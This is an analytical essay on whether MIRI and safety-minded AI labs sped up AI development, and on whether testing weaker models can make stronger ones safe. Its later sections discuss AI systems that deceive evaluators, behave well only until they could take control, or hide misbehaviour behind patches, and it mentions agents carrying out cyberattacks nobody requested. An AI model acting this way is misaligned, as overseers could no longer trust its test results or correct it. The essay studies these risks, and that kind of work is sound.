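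According to another note to the update, by 2024 Yudkowsky and Soares both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter. This view is close to Karnofsky's first objection. In 2012 Yudkowsky had challenged Karnofsky's doubt that any human team was up to the task. Yudkowsky and Soares still do not accept Karnofsky's other premise, that the default path is much safer. They expect that path to end in extinction, so they want to stop everyone, including themselves.

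### How the 2012 predictions have fared

Karnofsky's 90% estimate remains untested because nobody built the machine it was about. MIRI did not get that far, which supports the separate prediction that SI's work would most likely make no difference, but is not evidence that a launch would have gone badly. Nobody can fully judge the prediction about SI's work while the outcome of AI development is still open.

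So far, Karnofsky looks right about the theory. Soares wrote in 2018 that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, and that it was not meant to be useful to them yet. The companies that build the leading models took their methods from machine learning, not from MIRI's mathematics. In 2024 MIRI judged that the alignment field, including MIRI itself, had made little progress compared with what the problem required.

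Karnofsky's prediction that SI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem unimportant now looks mostly wrong. AI companies employ researchers to check whether their models have unintended goals, and by 2016 he had accepted that the problem was real. In his defence, these researchers mostly study degrees of bad behaviour in systems that people can retrain, whereas SI was distinguishing between two kinds of all-powerful maximiser.

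MIRI claims much of the credit for this change. Its 2018 list of achievements begins with "today's understanding that AI accident risk is important" and includes early statements of problems such as corrigibility, or how to build an AI that doesn't resist correction. In a fundraising post that year, MIRI also counted a forthcoming paper called "The Inner Alignment Problem" among its recent work. Inner alignment is the problem that training may reward one goal but produce a system with another. This is much closer to how companies now build AI than a water system that proves theorems is. Joar Skalse, who wrote the paper with four others, later helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

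Two papers from October 2026 on AI systems that improve themselves, *The Self-Improvement Problem* and *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, still cite the 2013 draft on tiling. The citations show only that researchers think its question is worth mentioning. That question could become practical if AI systems begin to design their successors with little human help, although Löb's theorem itself may not be the obstacle.

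Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment gives reasons to discount some of MIRI's credit. Open Philanthropy agreed that MIRI had publicised and clarified the problem early, but also believed that MIRI had put mainstream researchers off. *Superintelligence* succeeded with a message that Karnofsky thought MIRI had been delivering for years without much success. Others might have warned of the danger anyway once AI became impressive. Still, MIRI was writing about the problem in depth in 2001, when very few other people were, and the field would probably have started later without MIRI.

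Opinion on the 2012 post has divided along the same lines. About nine and a half years after Karnofsky wrote it, a reader asked online whether his judgement of SI had been correct, given what MIRI had since achieved. One critic of the tool proposal replied that his rebuttal still stood, and cited military drones as evidence. He said that officials had once promised that humans would always authorise a drone's actions, but within a decade the US Department of Defense had retreated to vaguer principles. He also thought that language models had blurred the line between tools and agents. He did not answer the question about SI's record.

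Any effect MIRI has had on the risk of extinction has probably come from changing what other people believed and worked on. In his 2016 account, Karnofsky counts the attention that MIRI and its allies drew to AI as an accomplishment. He does not consider there whether some people who became convinced that AI would be immensely powerful might have hurried to build it.

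## 2010 to today: whether organisations founded to make AI safe have sped up the danger

In February 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped the London company DeepMind find funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman is right, SI sped up the danger even though it built no AI itself.

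Reading that a superintelligent machine could decide the fate of the world may lead some people to conclude that nobody should build one, and others to conclude that careful people had better build it first. If the second group starts a project, it attracts money and talent, rivals respond, and AGI arrives sooner. This would make e positive in the formula for the change in risk, where e is the extra risk when somebody else launches first.

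The earlier arrival of AGI does harm only if people would have used the extra time well. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for speeding it up. He thought the safest course was probably for AGI to come soon but gradually. A common argument for this view is that if researchers hold back while computer chips keep improving, progress will be more sudden when they resume. The argument was stronger when makers of games and phones paid for most of the improvement in chips. AI companies now pay for a great deal of it, so a slower AI industry would also slow the growth of computing power.

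### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, knew SI's circle well. SI's Canadian sister organisation had given him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral research on machine superintelligence. He also took part in online discussions of Yudkowsky's essays, and Karnofsky noted in 2012 that Legg seemed to have something like tool AI in mind in one of those discussions. Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010. According to the *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz, Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel that year at Thiel's house in San Francisco, and Thiel's firm then invested in DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn was another early investor. Legg told an interviewer from LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

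All of this supports Altman's claim that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded, but we can only guess how much difference his help made. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and successful game designer, might have found another backer, though few investors would fund AGI research at the time. In 2012, a University of Toronto group with no connection to SI produced the result that persuaded large companies to spend heavily on neural networks. Google would probably have built a big AI laboratory after that anyway. The introduction may have given DeepMind a head start of a year or two, and it probably sped up the whole field by less.

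DeepMind's success then helped bring about OpenAI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which alarmed Elon Musk, an early DeepMind investor. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk, in an email that later came out in a lawsuit, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Earlier that year, in two blog posts that recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei.

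OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit with pledges of $1 billion. Its founders were worried about a race, and its 2018 charter promised that OpenAI would stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first, and help it instead. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, mainly hoping to influence it, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Yudkowsky has said that the launch of OpenAI destroyed an emerging spirit of cooperation among AI developers and badly damaged humanity's chances of survival.

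There is a good case that OpenAI sped up AI development considerably. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, but Google was slow to turn large language models into products. OpenAI kept making them bigger, released ChatGPT in November 2022, and set off a rush of spending by its competitors. Someone else would have done this eventually. The emails and blog posts show that fear of unsafe AI was one reason for founding OpenAI, but not that it was the only reason, or that Musk and Altman would have stayed out of AI if they had never heard of Yudkowsky.

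Amodei joined OpenAI from Google. He became its vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the introduction in Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, also invested. Ten years earlier, Amodei had warned Tallinn that people who tried to defuse a bomb they did not understand might set it off. Karnofsky also thanked Amodei for feedback on a draft of his 2012 post, adding that thanks did not imply agreement.

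Anthropic at first tried not to speed up other developers. It trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and by its own account chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. This is evidence for the companies' usual defence, that if one developer holds back another will go ahead. But the defence is weaker when the other developer is OpenAI, which also began as an attempt to make AI safe and had some of the same advisers.

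It is harder to say what would have happened without Anthropic. Most of its founders would presumably have kept working at OpenAI or another leading laboratory, so the field would have had much of their talent anyway. But Anthropic added another competitor at the frontier and gave investors a reason to put in more money. On the other hand, if its founders had stayed at OpenAI, that company might have gained a lead long enough to let it slow down, though it might not have chosen to.

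### Training from human feedback

Safety researchers can also speed up AI through their discoveries. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI's researchers were using on GPT-2 when they reversed the sign of the reward. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Legg, Amodei and others published an influential paper on it. People say which of two outputs from a model they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. Christiano wanted a way to train AI on goals that nobody can write down as a formula, which had been one of SI's central problems. The method also worked very well for making chatbots pleasant to use.

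In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stood by his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He did not think such research was automatically beneficial, and wanted people to judge it by whether it addressed real alignment problems. ChatGPT had been out for two months, and a critic in the comments blamed RLHF for most of its success. The critic compared ChatGPT's effect to investing another $10 billion in AI capabilities, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

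Christiano answered that ChatGPT drew so much attention because language models were already much better than people realised. He thought the public would have found out eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also thought that ordinary training on examples of good dialogue would have worked nearly as well, and that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good without him. The critic replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. The critic thought a better test would be a company that had taken up RLHF independently of Christiano's circle, but knew of none.

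They came closer to agreeing when they converted the extra investment into time. The critic put total investment in AI for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because much of the new money would go directly towards AGI and because ChatGPT might have greatly intensified the race. Both guesses were about the effect of the release, and RLHF could be responsible for only part of that.

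Microsoft soon released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies. One observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF. If the guess was right, the critic argued, companies needed RLHF to make a product they could sell. This is suggestive evidence for the critic's view, but it relies on a guess about how Microsoft trained one model.

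How much a few weeks matter depends on what researchers would do with them. Suppose a further year of safety research would lower the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. Losing four weeks would then add about 0.15 points to the risk, and losing 16 weeks about 0.6. RLHF was worth doing on either estimate if it, or the research it made possible, lowers the risk by a full point, but not if it only makes models seem safer. These numbers don't include the critic's other worry, that Microsoft and Google would be less careful than the existing AGI companies and would make regulation harder. Another reader thought regulation could become easier instead, since big companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and a frightened public might demand them.

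Christiano made two concessions that weaken his case more than the dispute over weeks does. First, certain follow-up methods for supervising AI needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. Second, he thought the strongest argument that safety researchers had done harm concerned their part in training large language models, not RLHF. Amodei's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 is an example of such training.

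### Visible problems and hidden ones

Wei Dai made a more general argument in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). Wei Dai calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, so that they are unlikely to release an AI while the problem is plainly unsolved. An "illegible" problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so they may release the AI without noticing it. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so it brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Wei Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems may have little value, or even do harm.

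Suppose an AI company will launch a superintelligent system as soon as it has solved every problem its directors know about. They know of one problem, which will take six years to solve, but not of a second, hidden problem, which a few outsiders will solve in five. The company launches in year six with both solved. Now suppose a team of talented safety researchers joins the company and solves the known problem in three years. The company launches in year three with the hidden problem unsolved, and the researchers' excellent work causes a disaster.

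The example works only if the company is willing to wait. If its directors will launch in year four regardless, the new team helps, because they launch with one unsolved problem instead of two. Several readers made this objection. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, began calling itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push leaders to release a system even if they were shown that it had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe.

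Wei Dai's argument is therefore strongest against safety work at the most careful companies. Solving the safety problems a careful company knows about shortens the time it waits before going ahead, but does not speed up a reckless company, which would not have waited. This fits how Dai came up with the argument, while trying to work out why he felt bad that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher he might have been expected to support, was joining Anthropic.

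Wei Dai advised making hidden problems visible, which he considered almost as good as solving them. One reader remarked that Carlsmith could do that from inside Anthropic. Many others asked for examples, and Wei Dai responded with a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). It includes the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking proper care and people's tendency to neglect risks when they are trying to do good, both of which Karnofsky could have put on his own list in 2012.

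Wei Dai also restated a reply that he attributed to Christiano. Sometimes researchers have to solve a visible problem, such as making today's models behave, before they can make progress on an obscure one, such as supervising an AI smarter than its supervisors. This is a good reply where the obscure problem really does depend on the visible one, but it doesn't justify every project that makes a current model better behaved, and Christiano had already said as much about RLHF. Another reader objected that people should be suspicious of any argument that something plainly good shouldn't be done because others might respond badly. Suspicion is reasonable, but the same reasoning would excuse research that simply makes AI more powerful, since such research is harmful only if someone uses it badly.

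### The case for careful developers

Amodei gave the companies' side of the argument at length in two essays in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how developers train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they are willing to hold a model back. Several groups can build powerful AI, so one company would not stop its development by abstaining. A company that builds AI carefully can publish its safety methods and show that caution is compatible with commercial success, and its models can help defend against careless or malicious ones. Amodei claims that Anthropic could in this way make the total risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. This is the right comparison, and Karnofsky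 used the same one against SI.

Anthropic is supposed to influence its rivals through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Many job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turn down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that although the leading company has the most influence, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

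This work may also need a company at the frontier. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, someone has to build strong models before anyone can learn how to make them safe, and it is better if the builder wants to learn this. His argument is weaker for 2021, because OpenAI and Google were already building such models and nobody had to found a new company to make them available for study.

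Karnofsky has worked at Anthropic since 2025. In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast that October, he argued that a company which takes safety seriously and stays competitive can develop protective measures that are cheap and practical enough for other companies to copy. That aim is much more modest than launching a machine to save the world. In 2023 he had written that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development, but he was less sure about a pause that bound only some developers. Anthropic made a similar argument in February 2026, when it revised its safety policy, which Karnofsky works on. The company warned that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

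Karnofsky has often disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. But his position is consistent with most of what he wrote in 2012. He objected then to launching an all-powerful agent based on an untested theory, whereas Anthropic releases a series of models and studies each one. His view of people who build agents to get ahead of rivals has changed. In 2012 he thought they were motivated by greed, and did not consider that they might sincerely believe their rivals were worse.

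In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley put the companies' case into numbers. Suppose a careful company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it launches first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping on its own would be a bad bet. In the earlier formula, q is 0.8 and p is 0.4. If the company has a 30% chance of launching first, taking part lowers the risk by six percentage points, provided that it has no effect on the others. But because it has a 70% chance of not launching first, it does more harm than good if its presence makes the others' launches more dangerous by more than about 8.6 points, perhaps by making everyone hurry.

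When judging the decision to found a company, the value of p has to come from a world in which that company never existed. By 2026 the race may be so fast that a rival's launch has only a 60% chance of going well. If the chance would have been 70% without Anthropic, because its founding helped speed up the race, then founding Anthropic was a worse decision than staying in the race is now. An argument that convinces Anthropic's staff to continue today may therefore do little to justify the company's creation. Every new entrant can also use the same argument, as Altman could in 2015.

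Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, makes a related criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety gains justify the race to superintelligence. He also points out that Amodei admits a company can still improve its rivals' safety practices from second place.

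Amodei does have some influence. He published his September essay on a Saturday morning, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly backed the idea of slowing down, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*. They probably wouldn't have responded that way to a charity. But agreeing in public is easier than slowing down. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, had explained that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, who included Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing everyone down together.

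### Faster progress and a six-week delay

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had staff at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. The company's main index of capabilities was growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

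METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers go faster. SI responded to the same danger with similar secrecy, and here too it makes the work harder to judge.

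The finding shows that a company founded over safety concerns can be among those advancing AI fastest. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so the result doesn't measure how much faster AI is advancing because the company exists. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation METR gave was that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would make its recent improvement look larger than it was.

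METR also checked Anthropic's judgement of its own models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A careful developer may therefore be slow to notice that it has crossed a threshold it set in advance. METR could make this assessment because Anthropic gave it access, which few companies would have done a few years earlier.

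In his September essay, Amodei had argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. He wrote that no incident had forced the decision. He called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

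Anthropic's pause will do much less to postpone the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In that model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic stopped one training run, but its researchers kept working with help from AI models. Christiano's lowest estimate was that the ChatGPT release had brought AGI forward by a week. The two figures come from different methods and neither is precise, but it seems that one company can more easily speed up the field by accident than slow it down on purpose.

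Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future models. Lifland expects this to matter more. If Anthropic kept it up, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They point out that Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

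Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was scathing about how little Amodei had offered to slow down. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had first thought that Amodei was offering to slow to 50, but now thought it was more like 85. Some readers on LessWrong doubted that Anthropic gave up anything by pausing, since it might have just finished training a model and been planning to spend the time refining it anyway. Others answered that faking a pause so publicly would be a foolish risk, because an employee would probably expose it.

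If the delay is genuine, it supports one of Wei Dai's premises, because Anthropic's leaders saw that their alignment and security fell short of the standard they wanted, and they waited. They would presumably have waited less if their safety researchers had made more progress by November. Wei Dai's argument would then apply to Anthropic, though so far only on a scale of weeks.

### Nobody should build it

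MIRI rejects the idea of a careful developer at the frontier. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if any group builds a superintelligent AI with anything like present methods and understanding, humanity will go extinct, however good the group's intentions. Two months later, MIRI's researchers published a draft international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and track AI chips to make sure everyone complied.

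MIRI considers the comparison between an 80% chance and a 60% chance meaningless because it thinks both figures should be close to zero. If so, a careful company helps no one by reaching superintelligence first, and whatever it has added to the race only does harm. MIRI still shares SI's pessimism about the default path but no longer hopes that it, or anyone else, could do better by building the machine first.

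Amodei thinks that halting development is neither feasible nor desirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But a company that has spent years trying to win a race is badly placed to notice that it should drop out. Wei Dai had the same worry about SI's team in 2012, and Anthropic has far more money at stake.

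Lifland takes a position between the two. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than America's lead, so careful companies cannot provide the time on their own. That seems right if the problem is as hard as he believes. But if Amodei is right that researchers could greatly reduce the risk with an extra year or two of study, a domestic slowdown might be enough, and it would matter a good deal who was ahead.

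## 2012 to today: whether testing can take the place of proof

In arguing for a careful company, Amodei assumes that researchers can learn from today's models how to make the next ones safe. Karnofsky assumed something similar in 2012, when he preferred ordinary software development because it advances by experiment. He wrote that launching a Friendly AI would be "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory". Yudkowsky's answer, which he has sharpened since, is that experiments cannot remove the bet, because nobody can safely experiment on an AI able to overpower humanity.

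### Two arguments from one premise

Set out in steps, Karnofsky's argument runs like this:

1. Complex plans usually fail unless people can try them, see what goes wrong and correct it.
2. Nobody can rehearse the launch of an all-powerful AI, so a team that relies on theory alone will probably fail, however careful it is.
3. Ordinary developers build a series of systems. Their mistakes come to light early, at a cost that people can bear, and the lessons of one system help with the next.
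4. Developing AI by experiment is therefore safer than launching it on the strength of a proof.

Karnofsky gave a small example of the third step. People would at first review a tool AI's proposals for collecting more data. Once particular steps of the review had clearly worked as intended, developers could let the AI skip them. The AI would gain independence gradually, one field at a time.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns what he calls the first critical try:

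1. At some point AI will be able to overpower humanity.
2. If an AI with that ability turns on people, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.
3. People can therefore learn only from the failures of AIs that lack the ability.
4. An AI that has it will differ from those weaker AIs in ways that matter for safety.
5. Engineers' methods often fail the first time they meet conditions that nobody could reproduce beforehand.
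6. Safety methods that passed every earlier test will therefore probably fail when it counts.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both start from the observation that first attempts tend to go wrong. Karnofsky applied it to a proof, and Yudkowsky applies it to the last step in a long series of experiments. Yudkowsky's argument counts against Karnofsky's third step, and so against his belief that the default path is fairly safe. It does not support SI's old plan, because an AI with a checked proof of Friendliness would also face a first critical try, with less experience behind it.

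That third step works only if AI gains power slowly enough for people to find and fix a fault before much stronger systems arrive. Weak systems must also resemble strong ones, or the fixes will stop working. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require a sudden jump in ability, because even if AI gains power gradually over ten years, some system will be the first that could win a fight with humanity. But it does require that system to differ from earlier ones in some way that makes the methods developed on them fail. A sudden jump would make such a difference more likely and leave less time to notice it.

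### Karnofsky's four difficulties

By 2022 Karnofsky doubted his own third step. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), he wrote that he wished AI safety research were like car safety research. Manufacturers crash test cars, and drivers try new models on quiet roads. These tests predict fairly well how the cars will do in traffic. If they miss a fault, the worst case tends to be a handful of accidents and a recall. He gave four reasons why a good test result might mean much less for an AI.

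He named one of them after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while seeming unusually clean but turned out to have run a sophisticated doping operation. Suppose developers catch an AI deceiving them, change its training, and then catch it less often. The test results would look the same whether the AI had become more honest, better at deception, or better at working out when someone would catch it.

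The more often dangerous AIs pass a safety test, the weaker a pass is as evidence of safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers think an AI is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that 95% of safe AIs pass their test. If only 5% of dangerous AIs pass, a pass raises the chance that the AI is safe from 50% to 95%. If half of dangerous AIs pass, the chance rises to only 66%. If dangerous AIs pass as often as safe ones, it stays at 50%.

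The King Lear problem remains even if the AI isn't hiding anything. In Shakespeare's play, the king gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, and they show their contempt as soon as they hold power. An AI might behave well while people can retrain it or switch it off, then behave differently once it has a real chance to take control. Nobody can cleanly test that situation. This problem is very close to the fourth step of Yudkowsky's argument.

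Karnofsky's third difficulty was that the right test subjects did not exist yet. Few AI systems in 2022 could deceive or manipulate their supervisors in the way he feared, so he compared safety researchers to doctors who can experiment only on laboratory mice. He thought suitable systems would arrive, but perhaps too late, because by the time anyone could study a human-level system, companies might be copying such systems as fast as they could. He suggested training models to misbehave on purpose while they were still too weak to do much damage.

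Finally, AI might surpass people so far that nobody can say what to prepare for. Such systems might cooperate so well that using one to supervise another would be hopeless, or they might reason with concepts that no human could learn. Karnofsky compared preparing for this to planning for first contact with extraterrestrials. He was not confident either way about whether it would happen.

He wrote that researchers might help by learning to read a model's internal workings, auditing a random sample of its answers with extra effort, or training it against simulated chances to seize power. He did not suggest going back to proof. A proof about what an AI is trying to do would in principle avoid the Lance Armstrong problem, but somebody would still have to write the right specification. All four difficulties are also at least as serious for a team that launches an AI without having tested anything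 like it. The essay therefore doesn't weaken his comparison with SI's plan, but by then he had much less reason to find the default path reassuring than in 2012.

### Before and After

Yudkowsky set out his side in June 2022, in a long list of the ways he expected AGI to be lethal. He accepted that people could learn a lot from weaker systems, and thought that with a hundred years and unlimited retries they would find out which ideas worked. But he expected some problems to stay hidden until it was too late, because an AI has little reason to consider replacing its makers until it could succeed. He roughly guessed that about half of the problems of superintelligence would first appear only after AIs had begun to deceive their programmers. Researchers could provoke these later problems early in a laboratory, but only the ones they foresaw.

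He had come to agree with Karnofsky on one point, that humanity's extrapolated volition was far too complicated to get right on a first try. He had lowered his demands accordingly, and wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that did some vital piece of work with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares, divides the development of AI into "Before", when an AI cannot kill everyone or resist people who want to change its goals, and "After", when it must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed. The online discussion *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces an example from the book's website. Suppose you are considering making your colleague Bob the dictator of your country, and you test him by making him the mock dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople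 could have beaten him up if he hadn't, and he had no army to send against parliament. Researchers could try to convince an AI that it has a real opportunity to take over, but to know whether the imitation was good enough, they would need a theory of how the AI thinks, and they could not have tested that theory on an AI that really could take over.

One critic in the discussion pointed out that two situations can differ only in ways that don't matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Mistakes are harmless Before and fatal After, but we can't tell from that alone whether going from Before to After is more like shipping a machine to Australia or sending a probe to Mars.

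Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected to the story about Bob. He argued that companies will give AI more power in steps rather than go straight from a mock mayor to a dictator. They will give one Bob an intern's work, a later one a manager's, and perhaps let another run a real town and then a province. He found it highly unlikely that all these Bobs would hide their intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks, and he expected increasingly large failures along the way. If the story ended badly, he wrote, people would have "had many shots and missed them all". But he agreed that AI systems running much of the economy could cause extinction if they all turned malicious at once.

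Barak's critics had two good answers. The first was that an AI clever enough to win would see that revealing itself early is a poor plan, so the failures people observe would come from other, clumsier AIs. The second applies even without a scheming AI. A company notices a fault but does too little to understand it, and applies a patch that only makes it rarer. The model is then usable, but its remaining misbehaviour is harder to detect. The company builds a stronger model and does the same again. It would get plenty of feedback this way, but would mostly learn how to make problems less visible.

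*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that even a disaster might not help. It argues that any catastrophe that leaves people able to respond would come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence, so people may draw the wrong lesson. For instance, if a terrorist used AI to create a plague, companies might say they had to hurry to build a better AI for defence.

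### How much carries over

In September 2025 Collier, who takes the danger seriously, reviewed the book critically in *More Was Possible*. She argued that its claim of a single shot tacitly assumes that existing AIs are too different from a superintelligence for anyone to learn from them. She thought this made sense only if AI leaps suddenly from below human ability to far above it, an idea the book mentions in its introduction and hardly defends. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on such a leap. In a later exchange, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she agreed that present techniques might fail but objected to the book's claim that they must.

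Yudkowsky is right that a gradual rise in ability still includes a first dangerous system. But Collier's complaint holds, because that fact alone cannot establish near-certain failure. The philosopher William MacAskill made the same point in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A defender of the book had said that work on current AIs was insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that it was insufficient, when researchers would also have help from nearly human-level AIs and might gain more time. He put the risk from AI between 1% and 10%. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a friendlier review, recommended the book to general readers but said it left crucial counterarguments unanswered.

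Yudkowsky (2026) responded with examples from engineering in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. NASA designed its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio, so that engineers on Earth could repair faults after it reached Mars. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive another update to correct the mistake.

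His other space example is closer to the question of testing. Mars Observer launched in 1992, after years of preparation by people who understood the relevant physics very well. NASA lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that vapours had leaked past a valve during the flight, built up in weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers can test a probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but they can't reproduce eleven months of weightlessness there. Yudkowsky stressed that the probe would have failed sooner without earlier missions and tests, but what NASA had learned from them was not enough to prevent the loss.

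He also said he had never wanted people to get everything right by pure theory, and wrote that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe. But in 2012 he had considered proofs essential.

The examples make failure on a first try plausible, but not close to certain. Yudkowsky himself says NASA's methods produce probes that work more often than not. He bases his pessimism on the claim that engineers understand probes much better than anyone understands the inner workings of AI. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that each level of ability brings some chance of an irreversible catastrophe, and that work on weaker AIs can substantially reduce that chance. He thought Yudkowsky had never properly considered how large the reduction might be. Another commenter described the whole dispute as a quantitative one about how much transfers from weak systems to strong ones, which seems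 right.

Whether testing can take the place of proof depends partly on how much time researchers have and how closely the AI they test resembles the first AI able to overpower humanity. As a rough calculation, suppose that a serious safety problem first appears in nearly human-level AI. Researchers can try a new solution every six months, and each has a 40% chance of working on the systems they have. The chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − 0.6ⁿ. If c is the chance that a working solution also holds for the first AI able to overpower humanity, the chance of success is (1 − 0.6ⁿ) × c.

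| Time before the critical try | c = 90% | c = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One year (two attempts) | 58% | 19% |
| Three years (six attempts) | 86% | 29% |

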